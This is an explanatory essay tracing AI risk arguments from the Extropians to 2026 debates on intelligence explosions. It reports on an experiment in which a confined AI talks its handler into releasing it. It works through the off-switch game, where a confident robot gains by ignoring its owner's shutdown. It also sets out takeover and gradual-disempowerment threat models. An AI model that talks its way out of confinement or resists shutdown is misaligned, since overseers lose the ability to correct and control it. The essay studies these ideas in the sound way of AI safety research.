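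He thought that the first superintelligence might have no rivals, and that the step from human level to superintelligence might take days. Like Vinge, he thought a confined machine might persuade its handlers to release it. He cited "preliminary experimental evidence", meaning a test in which Yudkowsky had played a confined AI and persuaded a volunteer to let him out. A few such conversations are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they do show that a person who has promised to keep an AI confined may be talked into releasing it.

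For reasons like these, Bostrom warned against predicting the arrival of superintelligence by extrapolating from earlier technological breakthroughs. But he still wanted people to build it "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers, above all from weapons made with molecular machines.

His argument depends on how large the two risks are. Suppose molecular weapons and superintelligence each have a 20% chance of destroying humanity. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from weapons, the total risk is 20%. If the weapons come first, people face both dangers and the total is 36%. But if a hurried superintelligence has a 50% chance of destroying humanity, and further research would reduce this to 20%, then hurrying gives a total risk of 50% and waiting still gives 36%. Bostrom asked for both care and speed, but did not explain how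 much speed people should give up for more care.

### Who thought of the paperclips

Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July 2003, and it appeared on his website within about a week. Yudkowsky had mentioned a mind "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" on the Extropians' list on 11 March. Yudkowsky's mention is the earliest known, but Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, so it is unclear from the dates who had the idea first.

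People's memories don't settle who came up with the paperclip example either. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. In 2023 he offered $200 for an earlier message he remembered writing, and nobody has publicly produced it. An older version of the wiki entry *paperclip maximizer* traced the idea to conversations between the two men, but an editor later credited Yudkowsky's post on the list. In a debate in January 2026, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said they might have originated it, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). All three had been on the same mailing list for years, and someone could easily have changed the park benches in the 1998 example to paperclips without remembering where the idea came from.

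They also drew different lessons from it. In Bostrom's version, programmers give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine whose makers gave it one goal but which internally developed another that looks random to people. Even a perfect description of what people want would not prevent that.

### Yudkowsky's repudiation

Yudkowsky kept revising his account of what a friendly machine should aim for. In May 2004 he joked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) that the new version should last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that the insight had taken two days. He proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. His standard in 1998 had been a moral truth that might require humanity's extinction.

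He later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier, including *Creating Friendly AI*, "completely obsolete". In September 2008 he explained his change of mind in a series of essays that included *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He wrote that his most embarrassing error was taking "a mysterious view of morality". He had treated "what is right" as an unknown that a superintelligence would fill in, without asking what could make an answer correct or why a machine would care about it.

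Yudkowsky had reason for alarm even if the original premise was true, because a machine may ignore moral facts even if they exist. Bostrom had raised this objection in 1998, and it was published alongside Yudkowsky's own comment, but Yudkowsky took several years to accept it.

### The cost of waiting

Others had known about the danger all along and wanted to go ahead. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he thought people had little choice. Sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would strike. A larger and more capable civilisation would be better able to survive it, and might even survive forever if it grew fast enough.

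This is mathematically possible. A civilisation with a 10% risk of destruction every century has a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years, and is almost certain to perish eventually. If growth halves the risk every century, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. But Moravec's case holds only if the machines that produce the growth remove more danger than they add.

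Max More remained an optimist. His *Principles of Extropy* (2003) still offered a framework for "continuously improving the human condition". In 2004 he proposed the Proactionary Principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which favours restricting a technology that might do serious harm even without proof that it does. More started from people's freedom to innovate. He thought anyone who wanted to restrict a technology should count the benefits lost as well as the harm avoided, judge both by scientific evidence rather than public fears, and keep any restriction in proportion to the risk. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) includes a version of the principle.

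An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies makes a similar complaint about Bostrom. It calls his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because he tries to prevent the worst outcome and neglects the opportunities radical change would open up. According to the essay, a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is also much more likely than one that kills everyone. That is plausible for climate change or war, but a machine whose goal was to turn all the earth's matter into paperclips would have no reason to leave survivors.

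The Proactionary Principle suits technologies that people can try out and then correct. A bad drug harms some patients, doctors notice, and regulators withdraw it. People might have time to correct mistakes with machines in the same way if superintelligence led to a surge, as More expected. But Bostrom thought it possible that superintelligence would take over within days, in which case even the first serious mistake could be impossible to correct.

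More's best point is that delay also leads to deaths, because people are dying of old age now and a superintelligence might be able to prevent it. Mindplex reports that he was still making this argument in 2026. About 55 million people died in 2003, roughly two-thirds of them from causes linked to ageing. If a superintelligence would have prevented those deaths, each year of delay meant about 37 million more deaths. The world's population was then about 6.3 billion, so a 1% chance of killing everyone was equivalent to an expected loss of 63 million lives. On these figures, a year's delay was worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

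Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could cure ageing quickly would expect fewer people to die because of the delay. Both would still have to estimate how much safer another year of research would make a superintelligence, and nobody had built one to learn from.

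## What later AI risk arguments took over

In 2003 most of these arguments existed only in conference papers, mailing-list archives and essays on personal websites. Over the next two decades they reached philosophy journals, bestselling books and AI companies. Two people can notice the same problem independently, so quotation and credit are better evidence of influence than resemblance. Later authors quoted or credited several of the earlier arguments.

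### Wiener's purpose and Russell's uncertainty

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, quotes Wiener's 1960 warning that we should be sure the purpose put into a machine is the one we really want. Wiener illustrated the warning with the monkey's paw, while Russell uses King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

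Wiener told people to make sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they wanted. Russell took up the same problem but doubts that people can do this, so he wants machines that are unsure what people want and learn about it from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two others, explains why such a machine might let people turn it off.

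Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the owner 10. Acting at once yields 2 points on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot waits, and the owner stops it whenever the action would do harm, the average is 6. The robot therefore does better by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the owner also makes the wrong decision one time in twenty, waiting is worth only 9.4, and the robot does better by ignoring the owner.

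Yudkowsky's 2001 design had the same attraction and the same weakness. But in 1998, three years before *Creating Friendly AI*, Russell had published on how machines can infer goals from behaviour, so the resemblance doesn't show that he took the idea from Yudkowsky.

### Good's explosion in philosophy

The philosopher David Chalmers brought Good's argument into academic philosophy with *The Singularity* (2010). He quoted Good's passage on an intelligence explosion and credited Solomonoff and Yudkowsky with the related argument about ever faster computers. He restated Good's argument in three steps: people will build AI as intelligent as humans, that AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and this will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

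Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Chalmers added the condition "absent defeaters" to each step, because a disaster might intervene, people or machines might not want to continue, or someone might prevent it. Chalmers also allowed centuries for the first step, which Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had expected within decades.

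Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also quotes Good. It opens with Hanson's growth modes and his calculation that another jump could make the economy double every two weeks. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because he thought it had too many meanings and an almost religious flavour.

Bostrom described the speed of an intelligence explosion as the design effort going into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the system supplies the effort and the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises in step with the system's ability, progress is steady, and if the difficulty falls, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom also marked the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. This is a better threshold than Good's, which compares the machine with only one person at a time.

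In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so a superintelligence would have goals that nobody chose and would kill everyone in pursuing them. An intelligence explosion is one way such a machine could arise, but the argument about its goals would apply equally to one built slowly.

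Researchers still use Good's and Yudkowsky's terms. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and takes the phrase "recursive self-improvement" from Yudkowsky's 2001 work. He also notes that Solomonoff and Moravec had used a step that recent economic models rely on, in which more efficient computing supplies more researchers. He calls this earlier literature "little-known", so the economists may well have arrived at the step independently.

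### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Ten years after their exchange on the Extropians' list, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about speed again in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. When Hanson asked for the analysis behind the idea of a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky replied that he was "hardly its inventor" and named I. J. Good.

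Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that it would have almost unprecedented effects. Hanson expected the next growth mode to double the economy every week to a month, after a transition of a few years at most. They disagreed mainly over whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

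Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and a large community of builders and users usually supplies those insights.

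Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the most important part, which was that an AI that could redesign itself would be improving the same intelligence that did the redesigning. This had hardly ever happened before. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change the brains they had evolved with, and science and writing had improved human thinking in the same limited way.

This led them to the question of how to use the past. Yudkowsky distinguished three situations:

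- **People can calculate every part precisely.** Engineers plotted the course of the first moon rocket before anyone had launched one.
- **There are many similar past cases.** Someone planning a building project should look at how long such projects usually take and ignore the reasons why this one seems different.
- **The causes themselves are changing.** The record is then unreliable, and people can draw only rough conclusions by thinking about the new causes.

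He put self-improving AI in the last group. Moore's law, for example, describes what happens when human engineers design chips. He expected progress to speed up if minds a million times faster took over the work, and wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if it didn't. He couldn't say how large the speedup would be.

Yudkowsky also objected that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category nearly settled the question in advance. Hanson answered that everything is new at some point, and people always have to understand it using ideas learned from older things. His ideas came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, while Yudkowsky had worked out his for himself and few others had tried them.

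Even so, Hanson put the chance that his series of jumps would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. He based his confidence that no single AI would take over mostly on how innovation spreads. Early forms of life seem to have wiped out all their rivals, but farming and industry spread widely because people could copy one another.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected the route that companies took. They discussed hand-coded AI and computer emulations of human brains, but today's leading systems are large neural networks that learn from data. Hanson's picture of innovation has held up well so far, since thousands of people contributed insights and several companies have similar systems. But AI systems have also begun to do the research that improves them, which Engelbart's tools never did, so the dispute now depends partly on measuring how much they speed up that research.

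### Measuring the loop

METR, which tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check all of these findings.

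Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, which is far more than the overall speedup. They may be overestimating, as programmers did in a 2025 METR trial when they thought AI had made them about 20% faster but it had made them 19% slower. Or they may be right about their own tasks, and something else is limiting the overall speedup.

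In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether a doubling of speed would lead to further doublings, as an explosion requires. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better program to work almost at once, while new chip factories take years. They calculate that one company's computers could soon run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it now employs.

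Like Eth and Davidson, they ask how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Their central estimates of this return for three areas of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

A shortage of computing power might hold back an intelligence explosion, because researchers need computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well extra thinking can make up for such a shortage, and its two models give opposite answers. Thinking substitutes for computing power quite easily in one model, but substitution is hard in the other, where useful experiments have to be as large as the frontier systems they are meant to improve. The made-up figures below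 show how much this difference matters. They use a standard economic formula that gives researchers and computing power equal weight, and they keep computing power fixed.

| Number of researchers, compared with today | Speed of progress if substitution is easy | Speed of progress if substitution is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 2 |

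In the right-hand column, even a million times as many researchers can only double the pace. Chan and colleagues think nobody yet has the data to choose between the two cases. They also lack direct evidence on how much training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow the loop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, took a similar position a year earlier. It calls the evidence for runaway growth in software inconclusive but recommends preparing for it.

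Ord found a mathematical reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts. Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, contrary to the assumption in many models. In one such formula, a quantity that starts at 10 reaches about 520 after one period, 24 million after two and more than 10^20 after three. He also showed that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. Benford's 1998 remark about friction led to much the same conclusion. Still, a minimum time per generation would not necessarily help anyone keep up. If each generation took a month and was ten times as capable as the last, a year would bring a trillionfold improvement.

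### Present estimates of an explosion

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, a view for which they cite Bostrom. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people reorganised around them.

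Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop this position and announce a research organisation to study it. They sort opinions by two questions, whether AI could transform society and whether slow-changing people and organisations will limit its effects, and answer yes to both. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a safe way to shorten them. More's surge depends on similar obstacles, though nothing suggests they took the idea from him.

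They take self-improving AI seriously but think the usual tests exaggerate how close it is. AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When they asked frontier systems to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues mention an automated paper that passed peer review, but at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference.

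The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this weakness may not matter much. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to invent new fields of mathematics. Mathematicians value new concepts for their own sake, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work, which they can test for. He expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The comparison has a limit, because a computer can often check a proof with little time or computing power, but testing a new way to train a frontier model may take months and a great deal of computing power.

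Two weeks later, two forecasters on his podcast discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put it at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at about 20%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) traces most of the gap to whether better AI could keep improving AI through many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of computers. Erdil thought the evidence for this was too weak to justify high confidence.

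Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and a colleague had put human-level AI about three decades away. The question in 2026 differed from the one Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over because it did not require a single AI to take over. But the estimate from Erdil, the sceptic, is now within a factor of three of Kokotajlo's, and both agreed that even Erdil's figure justified a serious plan.

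### What dropped out

Later AI risk arguments have largely dropped Vinge's opaque wall, the idea that nobody could write a detailed story that runs up to superintelligence and past it. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, is a scenario of just that kind. It may be wrong, but it is specific enough for readers to identify where. Ord uses "singularity" only for a formula that goes to infinity, and remarks that futurists often give the word "an almost mystical undertone".

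People today often can't foresee what will happen because they lack information. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much AI research is automated, how fast AI systems are improving and how companies supervise them. Some people already know much of this, and a law could make it public.

The claim that the Singularity is inevitable has weakened too. Vinge argued in 1993 that if the Singularity was possible, competition would make it inevitable. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, still thinks people can't prevent superintelligence altogether. But it wants the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each could verify, and to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants to pause the development of better algorithms until security and safety methods catch up. *On Dwarkesh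 Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that he sees a one in three chance that AI capable of overthrowing a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

The economist Noah Smith has revived part of Vinge's argument. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he quotes the 1993 passage and argues that slowing down can only postpone an explosion. Halving the pace of progress, for example, might move it from 2032 to 2037. He thinks governments could manage a slowdown if they were frightened enough, but not a complete halt. His objection to slowing down is strong if safety research done before the explosion is useless once it starts, but five years of work on the first machine's goals could be very valuable if those goals affect its successors' goals, as they would have to with Good's docile machine.

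### Dangers without a sudden break

Smith also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than what is already happening. AI went from struggling with four-digit sums to solving famous open problems in about three years, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the present pace.

Many of the risks can develop gradually. Wiener's bottle factory bankrupts its owner without improving itself. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano described a world in which people gradually hand decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, such as reported crime or company profits, until nobody can pursue goals that the targets leave out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a related argument about governments. Rulers have had to listen to citizens partly because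 they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines filled these roles, rulers would need citizens less, even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

Speed makes such problems harder to correct. A government can notice that tax revenue from wages is falling, argue about it and pass laws over twenty years, but probably not in six months. Chan and colleagues add that some defences are slower than the threats they counter. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one person at a time. A sudden break increases these risks, but the argument that they exist doesn't depend on one.

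### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians' list, debated these questions online. Mindplex published an account of the debate by a writer who openly sides with the transhumanists.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands how today's language models work internally, and that a superintelligence built the same way would inevitably kill everyone. He now considers Friendly AI a failed project. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. If enforcing the treaty led to a conventional war but humanity survived, he would call that a success.

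The others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, which they compared to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If three layers each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. This works well against accidents. It is less reassuring against a clever machine that searches for the holes, because the machine can act when they do line up. The group also discussed vaccines and other defences as a kind of immune system for technology, and whether people should enhance their own brains. Vinge had preferred enhancement in 1993, but Yudkowsky remained sceptical.

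"We've known each other for decades," Vita-More told the others, and added, "We're not aligned." They disagreed over whether people would get a second chance after a mistake, and over how much harm comes from doing without the technology. Their disagreement did not depend on whether superintelligence is possible.

### Whether the ancestry matters

Some critics think these origins count against the arguments. The science fiction writer David Brin raised this suspicion in his 1998 comment on Vinge, which placed the Singularity in a long line of hopes for transcendence, first spiritual and later technological. Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists and enthusiasts for nuclear power and space colonies had each pinned such hopes on a favourite science. He noticed that believers often felt contempt for the society around them. Brin meant this as a warning rather than a refutation, since he thought a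 singularity highly likely himself. One of his reasons was that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is itself a hope of the kind he described.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Their acronym covers transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and, like it, rank people by intelligence. They also argue that the movements drive the race to build general AI while present harms fall on people with little power.

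Haldane imagined selective breeding, and Julian Huxley became president of the Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after his essay on transhumanism. Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians' list in 1996 and apologised for it in 2023. The movements also share members, as the list's archive shows. It is less clear that one ideology explains why companies build AI, since expected profit would be reason enough.

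In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer and astrophysicist Adam Becker criticizes both the hopes and the fears. He thinks the ideas of superintelligence and endless expansion into space rest on poor science, and appeal to wealthy technologists because they turn every problem into a technical one and promise an escape from death. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the panic about rogue machines and the hype about utopia both rely on metaphors that mislead lawmakers.

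An argument's origins can't make it false. The astronomer Johannes Kepler believed in astrology and the music of the planets, but he was right that planets move in ellipses. Likewise, whether a machine with a badly described goal is dangerous doesn't depend on who pointed it out. As the January debate showed, the same origins also led to opposite conclusions, More's optimism and Yudkowsky's alarm, so they can hardly discredit both.

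Not all the concerns started with transhumanists. Wiener found the prospect of abolishing death terrifying, and he published his warning about purposes 28 years before the first issue of *Extropy*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it as a means of control. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed and had to stop them from scoring well by falling over. Both men saw that a measure can differ from what people want, and neither relied on a theory of superintelligence.

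Later agreement is weaker evidence. Hinton and Bengio built their careers on neural networks rather than futurism, but Bostrom's book had been in print for nine years when they began to warn the public in 2023. Warnings from people who have read the same book don't each count as independent confirmation. Their agreement still has some weight, because their technical knowledge put them in a good position to notice mistakes in the argument.

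Gebru and Torres also make an objection that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a list of things it should and should not do. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can write such a list for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so they recommend building systems for well-defined tasks. Their objection is close to Wiener's worry that people would give machines the wrong purposes, and many people who fear superintelligence would agree with it.

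Where a claim came from matters more when it rests on someone's judgement. Anyone can check Ord's mathematics or repeat an estimate of the returns to research. A forecast of 20%, 33% or 50% combines such evidence with intuitions that nobody can fully spell out, and those intuitions come partly from the people a forecaster spends time with. People who have discussed an intelligence explosion for twenty years may find it too easy to imagine, and people who have mocked the idea for that long may find it too hard. The best check is to write predictions down and compare them with what happens, as Todd did with recent AI forecasts.
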